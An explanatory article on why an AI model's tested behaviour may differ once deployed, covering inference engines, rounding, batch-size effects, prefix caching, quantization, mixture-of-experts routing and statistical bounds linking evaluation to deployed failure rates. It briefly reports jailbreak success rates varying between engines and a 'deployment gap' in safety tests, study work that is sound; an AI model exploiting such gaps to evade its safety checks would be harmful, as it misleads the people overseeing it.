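# Does a tested AI model behave the same once deployed? Differences between training, evaluation and serving computation

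## What turns a trained model's weights into an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Training produces a file of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. To produce an answer, software has to load the weights, convert the user's words into numbers, run those numbers through the network on accelerator chips such as GPUs, and convert the results back into words.

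Before a model's release, developers and outside testers evaluate it by giving it test prompts and counting, for example, how often it solves a problem or refuses a dangerous request. Each evaluation runs on one combination of software, hardware and settings. Training may have used a different combination, and the public may later use the same weights on a third. Developers therefore still have to ask whether a good test result holds for the model people use.

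### One request, step by step

An inference engine is the software that generates text from a model's weights. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces requests like "The capital of France is" through vLLM, a widely used engine. Other engines follow the same general steps.

A chat product first wraps the prompt in a template, a fixed pattern of special markers that separates the operator's instructions from the user's words and shows where the reply should start. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Training and inference both depend on this vocabulary file (Cesarano and Monperrus, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). If the numbering changed between the two, the weights would apply to the wrong tokens.

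Next comes the forward pass. Each token number selects a list of numbers, and the network sends these lists through a stack of layers. A layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications with the weights, plus an operation called attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the list for each later one. From the list at the final position, the last layer computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

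p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "the" and "located", with logits 5, 4 and 2. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%. At temperature 0.5, they are 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so a lower temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. At temperature 0, the engine always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Operators can also restrict which tokens can be sampled. A "top-p" setting of 0.9 keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which at temperature 1 would exclude "located".

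The engine appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. It stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, when the output reaches a length limit, or when the output contains a stop phrase set by the operator. Because each chosen token becomes part of the next input, changing one token early in an answer can change everything after it.

### Number formats

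Computers store the weights and all intermediate results in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a decimal example with three significant digits, where the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4 but the stored result is 1250. Formats with fewer bits round more coarsely but take less memory and less time to move.

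| Format | Bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number | Memory for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1.0000001 | about 3 × 10^38 | 32 GB |
| FP16 | 16 | 1.001 | 65,504 | 16 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | 1.008 | about 3 × 10^38 | 16 GB |
| FP8 (a common variant) | 8 | 1.125 | 448 | 8 GB |
| FP4 (a common variant) | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 GB |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently, and BF16 covers the range of FP32 but is less precise than FP16. Between 4 and 8, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/32. Logits of 5.00 and 4.99 therefore both become 5.00, and what were a first and a second choice are now tied.

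Quantization stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit format has at most sixteen distinct values, so quantization software gives each small group of weights its own scaling factor. Storing these factors adds a little to the memory figure above.

The name of a format does not fully specify the arithmetic. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes how, for a model that nominally runs in BF16, some software rounds to 16 bits after every operation, while other software keeps certain intermediate results in 32 bits and rounds once at the end. "INT4", a common label for 4-bit integer weights, specifies even less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) lists other details needed to identify an INT4 model, including the quantization method, the size of the weight groups, the sample data used to guide the rounding and the layers left unquantized.

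### Caches, batches and kernels

Rerunning the network over the whole text for every new token would repeat nearly all of the work, so engines keep a key-value cache (KV cache). It holds the two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that attention needs from each earlier token in each layer. The cache takes up a lot of memory. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and 32 layers, each key and each value has 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes, so each token needs 128 kilobytes across all layers. *Stream2LLM* (2026) puts the total at about 4.0 GB for one request of 32,000 tokens.

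Reading a prompt and writing an answer load the hardware differently. The engine processes all the prompt's tokens together, and the chip's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch all the weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Engines therefore process many users' requests together as a batch, so that one fetch serves them all. According to Gordic, vLLM can re-form the batch after every step, adding new requests and removing finished ones, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

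The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each carry out a mathematical operation on the chip. Engineers write many kernels for the same operation, each fast for a certain chip or batch size, and they also fuse several operations into one kernel to reduce memory reads and writes. These variants are mathematically equivalent, but they may round at different points or add the same numbers in a different order, which can change a floating-point sum.

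### Why training and serving use different engines

A training engine must also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. This requires the intermediate results of the forward pass and a reverse version of each operation. Because the training text already exists, the engine can process all the positions at once instead of generating token by token. An inference engine never computes gradients, and its designers optimise it for many simultaneous users, quick replies and low memory use.

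These aims have led to separate software. Common training engines include FSDP and Megatron, and common inference engines include vLLM and SGLang. The two kinds differ even in small details. Ke and colleagues note that vLLM merges the three matrix multiplications that open an attention layer, while Hugging Face Transformers, a library often used in training, may run them separately. Some kernels written for inference cannot run in a training engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026, 121 of them software that users run themselves. The surrounding software is larger still. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, which drew in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

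Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers, needs both engines. The inference engine writes sample answers, known as rollouts, and the training engine recalculates the probability of each token in them to adjust the weights. The two engines often assign different probabilities to the same token even though they hold the same weights, a gap engineers call training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this gap through one sentence of an answer to a competition mathematics problem by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The inference engine produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines nearly agreed at most positions, but where the inference engine wrote "that", the training engine gave its highest probability, about 56%, to a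 colon and a line break.

### Networks that compute differently on purpose

Some networks are designed to compute differently in training and in use, and two older techniques are the clearest examples.

In *Dropout* (2014), Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues proposed switching off random units of a network during training so that units do not depend too heavily on one another. When the trained network is in use, every unit stays on and the weights are smaller to compensate. For instance, if each unit stayed on with a probability of one half during training, halving its outgoing weights gives the next layer the same input on average. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions researchers who deliberately leave dropout on after training and run the network several times, because the spread of its answers gives a rough idea of its uncertainty.

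Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard range by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training, both figures come from the small batch of examples the network is processing at that moment. A value of 6 becomes 0.5 if the batch has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, but would usually become a different number in another batch. That is tolerable in training but awkward in use, when "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically" (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*). The method therefore switches to fixed estimates of the mean and variance once training ends.

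The switch is intentional, but the fixed figures are only estimates. *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) notes that they can be inaccurate, which hurts performance when the training batches are small. Layer normalisation uses only the values within a single example, so it performs the same operation in training and in use. Language models generally use it or a close variant.

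These differences are acceptable because the designers knew about them and compensated for them. PyTorch, the library beneath many engines, has a command that switches a network out of training mode, and vLLM runs it when it loads a model. If an engineer forgot that command for a network with dropout, users would get a model with parts randomly missing, which is normal during training but a fault in deployment.

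### Five kinds of difference

A model's configuration is everything that determines how it computes: the weights, number formats, software, hardware, sampling settings and text formatting. The evaluated configuration is the one testers ran, and the deployed configuration is the one that serves users. The two can differ in five ways: rounding, deliberate approximation, sampling settings, text formatting, and routing to another model or server.

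Rounding differences appear when two systems carry out the same formula in different ways. With prefix caching, many engines save and reuse the cache for an opening passage that several prompts share. The engine then processes a prompt in separate pieces, which changes the order of some additions. Pape and colleagues switched prefix caching off while testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 198 hard science questions. The score rose by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions, with the engine Ollama and fell by one question with another engine, llama.cpp. They found no numerical optimisation that consistently helped or hurt.

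In deliberate approximation, the operator replaces the original calculation with a less demanding one. Quantization is the standard case. Verma compared Alibaba's Qwen3-14B in BF16 with a 4-bit version and found almost no change in general knowledge (down 0.70 points) or school mathematics (up 0.61), but a loss of 3.04 points in programming. That loss is five problems out of 164, and it did not recur when Verma repeated the comparison on a model from the French company Mistral. It is therefore weak evidence about programming in general, but it shows why a good result on one benchmark is not enough to approve a quantized model for every use.

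Sampling settings take effect after the network has computed its logits. By default, Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared; a logit of 5.0 drops to about 4.5. When Pape and colleagues removed the penalty, the DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 11.67 points. The penalty probably lowered the score so much because written arithmetic has to repeat the same digits and words.

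Text formatting changes the input before the network receives it. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the front of prompts, even when Pape and colleagues had formatted the prompts themselves and requested raw input. Removing that token raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.34 points.

Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, answers a request. Of the 200 engines and services that Pape and colleagues counted, 28 were aggregators or routers, which pass a request to one of several providers and may try another if the first attempt fails. The weights behind a model name can also change. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Users had no public record of changes and no earlier version to return to, so they could not tell which part of the system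 was responsible.

Pape and colleagues think operators can largely correct the differences caused by hidden tokens and default penalties by aligning and checking the prompts and settings. They consider it impractical to remove all the numerical differences, because those come from the same optimisations that make large-scale serving fast enough.

### A result belongs to a configuration

A test result describes a configuration, not the weights alone. Verma argues that each result should be read as the score of a particular model, measured in a particular way and run on particular software under a particular workload. In an extreme example, Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with the same weights, prompts and scoring rule, and varied only the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, which cut off every answer.

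A score of 0.08% clearly doesn't reflect the model's real ability, but smaller shifts are easier to miss. Pape and colleagues ran five models on five inference engines and on a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the model's software used for comparison. They kept the weights, hardware and requested sampling settings the same and used greedy decoding. The largest gap between two engines on one benchmark was 16.6 points, much of it due to the hidden token and the repetition penalty. For the DeepSeek model, the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also differed by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues use the term "deployment gap" for the risk that a model passes its safety tests on one engine but behaves differently on the engine that serves the public.

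These figures are maxima, and typical differences are smaller. In the same experiments, Qwen3 30B's scores on GSM8K stayed within 0.09 points across all the engines, and in 19 of 20 comparisons the models kept the same ranking as on the reference implementation. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, also found that the effect varied among three models of about one billion weights. Under greedy decoding, a change of software moved the scores of Google's Gemma model by at most 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but moved those of Meta's Llama model by up to 0.055. Both teams tested small or medium-sized open models, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial systems remains uncertain. Their results do show that identical weights don't guarantee an identical score. Yet among 2,257 papers that used locally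 run models and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

Test prompts may not resemble what people really ask, a separate problem that often accompanies differences in computation. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which Ioffe and Szegedy define as a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs. A safety test made of short English questions may be a poor guide to long conversations in Portuguese, even if the evaluated and deployed configurations are bitwise identical, meaning equal in every binary digit of every result. A perfectly representative set of prompts can also mislead if the deployed software adds an extra token. Running the same prompts through both configurations will expose a difference in computation, but not whether the prompts resemble real use.

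## Why do the same weights give different answers?

Rounding can make the same weights give a prompt one answer when the engine processes it alone and another when it shares a batch with other prompts. This can happen even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice and so should produce the same text every time from the same weights, prompt and software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluations, regression tests and the use of one model to grade another all rely on this repeatability.

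### Rounded addition depends on order

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. For example, a calculator might round to three significant digits after every step. If it adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Exact addition gives 1008 either way.

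The formats used in language models have the same problem. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first brings the total up to the next available number above 1, about 1.008, while adding each of them to 1 in turn leaves it at 1. FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but more digits only make rounding errors smaller and don't eliminate them. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up each time in Python, which uses 64 bits. The sums came to 102 different totals, all within about 10^-16 of the exact answer, zero.

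A matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products for each number in its output, and a forward pass contains hundreds of these multiplications, so the order of addition can affect the result in many places.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most of these errors have no visible effect, but they can change the output when two tokens have almost the same logit. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two setups produced identical text up to a certain point. In the first setup, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the second, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

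How often a token changes between types of GPU depends on two quantities. The margin, g, is the gap between the two highest logits. The shift, Δ, is how much that gap changes when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. A token can change only if the shift is larger than the margin. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

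The margin is usually wide. Its median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and a margin of 4 already makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of positions the margin was below 0.1, and in BF16 the median shift was 0.063. Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance that a given token changes as

p = ½ × E[P(g < |Δ|)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the margin is smaller than the shift, averaged over the observed shifts. The factor of one half accounts for shifts in the other direction, which would widen the margin. In an answer of L tokens, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p were 0.3%, an answer of 200 tokens would diverge 45% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens 95% of the time. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that margins and shifts are independent, but its predictions were typically within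 a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates.

These measurements also suggest that no level of precision prevents every change. For margins below 0.1, the share of near-ties was roughly proportional to the margin, so reducing the noise tenfold would reduce the number of changes about tenfold but not eliminate them. When Cooper and colleagues used FP32, the median shift fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, but up to 0.51% of problems still got a different answer on another GPU.

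The same noise seems to do little harm inside the network. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studied activation probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal values, and confirmed an earlier finding that batch size barely changes those values while the model processes a prompt. The noise causes trouble when two words have nearly equal scores, because a tiny difference can then change which word the engine picks.

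### The usual explanation and its correction

Parallelism was the usual explanation for why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order the second time. A GPU can divide a long sum among many cores. If each core uses an operation called an atomic add to add its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues also attributed the order to the scheduling of parallel threads.

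In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines argued that this explanation misses the real cause. A language model's forward pass usually contains no atomic adds, which are the operations with an unpredictable order. There are normally enough independent sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself, and where several cores share a sum, the kernel can combine their subtotals in a fixed order. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets bitwise identical results. An inference server that receives exactly the same set of requests also gives the same outputs.

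A server processes each user's request in a batch with other users' requests. The batch size varies with the server's load, which no single user can see or control. Most kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many others the hardware processes with it. Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms reached a million. Each calculation gave exactly the same result when run again.

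In this process, only the size of the batch matters, so no information passes from one request to another. The problem also affects services that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs, not just those on GPUs.

### How batch size changes the order

Three operations in the forward pass add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Language models commonly use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides each number in a token's list by the root mean square of the whole list, so the kernel must first add up the squares. When the batch contains many tokens, each core can process a whole list by itself. When there are only a few tokens, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel divides each list among several cores and then combines their subtotals. If the cores rounded like the three-digit calculator from before, one core adding 1000, 4 and 4 in sequence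 would get 1000, but if a second core added the two 4s, the combined total would be 1010.

In matrix multiplication, kernels cut the output into rectangular tiles and give each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which is too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel may then also divide each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K. GPUs also have circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Tensor cores support several block sizes, and the order in which they add numbers may depend on the size. A small batch would leave most of a large block unused, so the software switches to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores.

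Attention is harder still, because its sums run over all the earlier tokens and grow with the conversation. When the engine generates one token at a time, there is little other work to divide, so kernels split the list of earlier tokens into pieces. A list of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer, longer pieces on a busy one.

How the engine divides a single request can also affect the result. Suppose a kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks of 32. If it processes 128 tokens together, they fill four blocks and produce four subtotals. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the 80 need three blocks and the other 48 need two, which produces five subtotals.

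### One prompt, a thousand answers

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

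With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. Changing the kernels was enough to remove the variation, which is good evidence for the explanation. But the test involved one prompt and one model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Verma also saw a single prompt produce different answers in different batches, and cautions that this result doesn't show how common the problem is either. Verma adds that a fixed batch size doesn't guarantee an exact repeat, because scheduling, precision settings and engine versions can also change the calculation.

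Other tests have found the effect in smaller models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that one prompt gave three or four distinct outputs across 50 trials with Qwen3-8B in which only the batch size changed. A harder test used randomly assembled batches of prompts that shared opening passages of different lengths, and it produced as many as 18 distinct outputs. Cooper and colleagues repeated whole benchmarks on the same GPU with differently composed batches, and 0% to 25% of the paired answers differed, depending on the model and benchmark.

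### Different GPUs

Changing the GPU can change the order of addition even if the batch stays the same. Cooper and colleagues ran their three models on three generations of Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100, with identical software and greedy decoding. In BF16, at least two of the GPU types produced different text for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark.

Part of the reason is that software often selects a kernel by timing several candidates on the machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs and got the same settings for only three of nine typical matrix multiplications. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine because the leading candidates were almost equally fast. Tensor cores from different generations also round intermediate sums differently, and Nvidia does not officially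 document how.

Some apparent hardware effects come from differences in the prompt. The chat template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' runs extended past midnight, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs, so they fixed the date for all their reported tests.

The number of GPUs can also affect a model's answers. Operators often split a model across several GPUs, which each calculate part of a sum before combining the parts, so two GPUs produce different subtotals from four. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities generally varied more with four L40S GPUs than with two, but found no consistent pattern on the A100.

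### Saved caches

Pape and colleagues ran a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B twelve times on vLLM with greedy decoding, sending requests one at a time, which removes the effect of batch size. Its score on science questions still varied, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points. On SGLang, the score never changed. Something other than batch size must have differed between the vLLM runs, possibly the prefix cache.

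Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, isolated the effect of this cache. Open models with 7 to 14 billion weights worked as agents on 80 tasks, calling software tools and responding to the results. Each task took about ten requests, sent one at a time under greedy decoding. With prefix caching off, a second run reproduced every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations, 277,280 tokens in total. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks diverged from the uncached run.

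An agent resends its whole transcript, including the model's own earlier words, with each request. If the engine uses the cache, it reuses the keys and values computed when the model generated those words one at a time. Without the cache, the engine recalculates them together in a large block, often with different kernels. A change in the order of additions is the likely explanation for the different answers, but Patodiya did not trace the individual additions to confirm it.

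Quantization made the effect much larger. For Qwen2.5-7B on the engine llama.cpp, caching changed 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights, 59.5% with 8-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. At 3 bits, caching changed the margin between the top two tokens by 4.9 times as much as at 16 bits, while near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values, and ran them on the ordinary 16-bit kernels, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the kernels llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, which also round intermediate values to 8 bits. Other engines may behave differently.

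Repeating a cached run did not always give the same result either. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations and reuses the one most similar to the new prompt. Two successive runs differed on 31 of the 80 tasks with this cache on, and on one task with it off. When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each test, both the cached and the uncached calculations repeated exactly.

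The server's behaviour is predictable if you know what is in its cache, but users usually can't see the cache, and its contents depend on earlier requests. A developer who records a failure and sends the same prompt again may therefore get a different answer, even on an otherwise idle machine.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which replaces part of a layer with many parallel subnetworks, the experts. For each token, a small router scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each of these layers.

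A rounding error can also change which expert the router selects when two have almost the same score and only one place is left. The two experts have different weights, so the swap may change the layer's output by far more than the original error, before the engine selects a token. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the selected experts can differ between runs or between machines for this reason.

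In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the selections differ. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems on SGLang, then ran the same text through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of the routers selected different experts. Since each token passes through dozens of routers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Two separately written engines probably disagree more than one engine does with itself at different batch sizes, so these figures likely overstate the differences users of a single service would see.

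Some mixture-of-experts systems also let other people's requests affect an answer in a way that has nothing to do with rounding. To spread the work evenly, they limit how many tokens each expert can process. *MegaBlocks* (2022) gives the usual formula:

expert capacity = (number of tokens ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take ten tokens. If the router assigns 13 tokens to the same expert, three of them skip it and continue to the next layer without its contribution. In a batch that mixes several requests, tokens from another request may fill the last places. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such a model is deterministic only for a whole batch, not for a single request. Raising the limit to fit the busiest expert would solve this, though it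 would require more computation, whereas exact arithmetic would not.

### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues observe that a small change in the text, such as replacing "the" with "that", may not affect whether an answer is correct. To measure how much scores vary, they ran four open models under greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations of the scores across these setups on AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

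| Model | AIME'24 score, BF16 | AIME'24 score, FP32 | MATH500 score, BF16 | MATH500 score, FP32 | AIME'24 answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 1.59 points | 0.23 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0.83 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
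| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 0.94 points | 0.13 points | 119 tokens |

The figures of 9% and 9,000 tokens are standard deviations across setups. Later papers often quote them as the largest differences between setups, which were actually greater. With 12 setups and 30 problems, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means that the best and worst scores differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. Much of this spread is due to the small size of AIME'24, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

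The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Their longer outputs have more tokens where a change can occur and more text afterwards for it to affect. In BF16, the first DeepSeek model's answers to MATH500 problems diverged after 65 tokens on average. In FP32, few diverged, and those that did were identical for about the first 1,800 tokens.

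Many evaluators average several randomly sampled answers instead of using greedy decoding, which reduces the variation in scores between setups. When Yuan and colleagues tested the first DeepSeek model in BF16 at a temperature of 0.7, its AIME'24 score had a standard deviation across six setups of 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was higher in FP32, at 0.7 points, so by then chance in the sampling was probably a larger source of variation than rounding.

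Patodiya's results also suggest that numerical differences make individual answers unstable without making a model better or worse on average. On school mathematics problems, caching changed the text of 3.5% of answers with 16-bit weights and between 41% and 48% with quantized weights. Only 20 of 1,300 answers changed between correct and incorrect. Of these, 13 were correct only with caching and seven only without it, a split too even to show a real effect on accuracy. It is unclear whether the same holds for the longer agent tasks, because the models solved fewer than a fifth of them in every configuration. Such changes can have little effect on an average over hundreds of problems, but a safety test may depend on whether the model refuses one particular request.

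## How close must two systems be for a test result to carry over?

A safety test usually supports a claim about how often a model fails, such as that it gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Batch size, caching and the type of GPU can all change the text the model produces, so the developer has to work out how much the text can change before the claim is no longer true.

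Suppose we draw a prompt at random from the intended uses and run the model on it. P is the probability distribution over pairs of prompt and answer under the evaluated configuration. Q is the corresponding distribution for the deployed configuration, with the same mix of prompts. The deployed configuration has reliable inference behaviour if Q is close enough to P that the test's conclusions about failures still hold.

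How close the two systems must be depends on the claim being made. A shift of half a percentage point hardly matters if a developer claims that a model solves about 70% of school mathematics problems. But if the developer claims that the model fails once in a million conversations, a shift of a thousandth of a percentage point could make the true failure rate eleven times the claimed rate.

When two configurations are bitwise identical, Q equals P and every conclusion carries over, including any mistaken ones. Most conclusions don't require an exact match, though. For example, a test that counts refusals gives the same result whether an answer places Richard Feynman's birth in Queens or in New York City. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking neural network computations that accepts a result if the error of each operation stays within a range set for that operation, so two machines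 don't have to agree on every bit. But a tolerance on the numbers inside a network doesn't by itself limit how often the model fails. To get that limit, we also need to know how small differences in probability affect the failure rate.

### A limit that covers every kind of failure

The simplest link is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the differences over all possible outputs y:

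TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the earlier example with three tokens, "Paris", "the" and "located" had probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. If the deployed configuration gave them 68%, 27% and 5%, the differences would be 2, 1 and 1 points, and the total variation would be 2 points. No set of tokens could gain or lose more than that. A set of failures F is also an event, so

|Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

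This holds for any F, even a type of failure that no tester has thought of.

Nobody can calculate the total variation over whole answers directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Evaluators can instead measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one token at a time:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The logarithm measures how much more probable each output is under P than under Q, and the sum averages this over the outputs that P produces. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. The shift from 70%, 26% and 4% to 68%, 27% and 5% comes to about 0.0016 nats.

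KL divergence is useful here because it adds up over a text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule to pairs of engines that nominally hold the same weights. The divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the preceding texts that the first system would write. An evaluator can therefore let the evaluated configuration write some answers, run the same answers through the deployed configuration, and add up the differences. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a limit on the total variation:

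TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

| KL per token (nats) | Tokens in the answer | Total KL (nats) | Limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 (no limit at all) |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.0000002 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is smaller than the shift in the "Paris" example, but over 1,000 tokens it only limits the total variation to at most 0.71. This limit scales with the square root of the divergence, so making it ten times tighter requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. A limit of 0.01 requires a divergence of 0.0000002 nats per token.

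These limits add to the uncertainty of the test itself. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it never fails in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the evaluated configuration fails less than 0.1% of the time. If the total variation is at most 0.01, the deployed configuration could fail up to 1.1% of the time. With a limit of 0.71, it could fail up to 71.1% of the time.

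Pinsker's inequality treats common and rare events alike, which makes it too pessimistic about rare ones. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) present a refined version that is much tighter for small probabilities. It applies to failure rates because sorting answers into failures and non-failures can never increase the divergence between two systems. If the total divergence is ε nats and the evaluated failure rate is p, the deployed failure rate q satisfies

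q ≤ p + √(2pε) + 2ε

With p at 0.1% and ε at 0.0002 nats, an exact calculation lowers the limit on q from 1.1% to about 0.2%. This helps only when the divergence is tiny. If the total divergence is 1 nat, the exact calculation still allows a failure rate above 60%.

### Why rare failures need a limit on ratios

Some failures matter at rates far below 0.1%. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations happens 100 times a day. A total variation of 0.01 would allow a million failures a day. The refined inequality, with a divergence of 0.0002 nats, would still allow about 42,000 failures a day.

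KL divergence is an average, so it can hide a large difference that occurs only rarely. Suppose two systems agree except after one unusual passage, where they differ by 1 nat, and the passage appears in one text out of a million. The average divergence per text is then only 0.000001 nats. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a limit on the total divergence over a text, however small, does not limit the largest divergence at a single token. The passage may also stop being rare after release, because a user who discovers it can type it on purpose.

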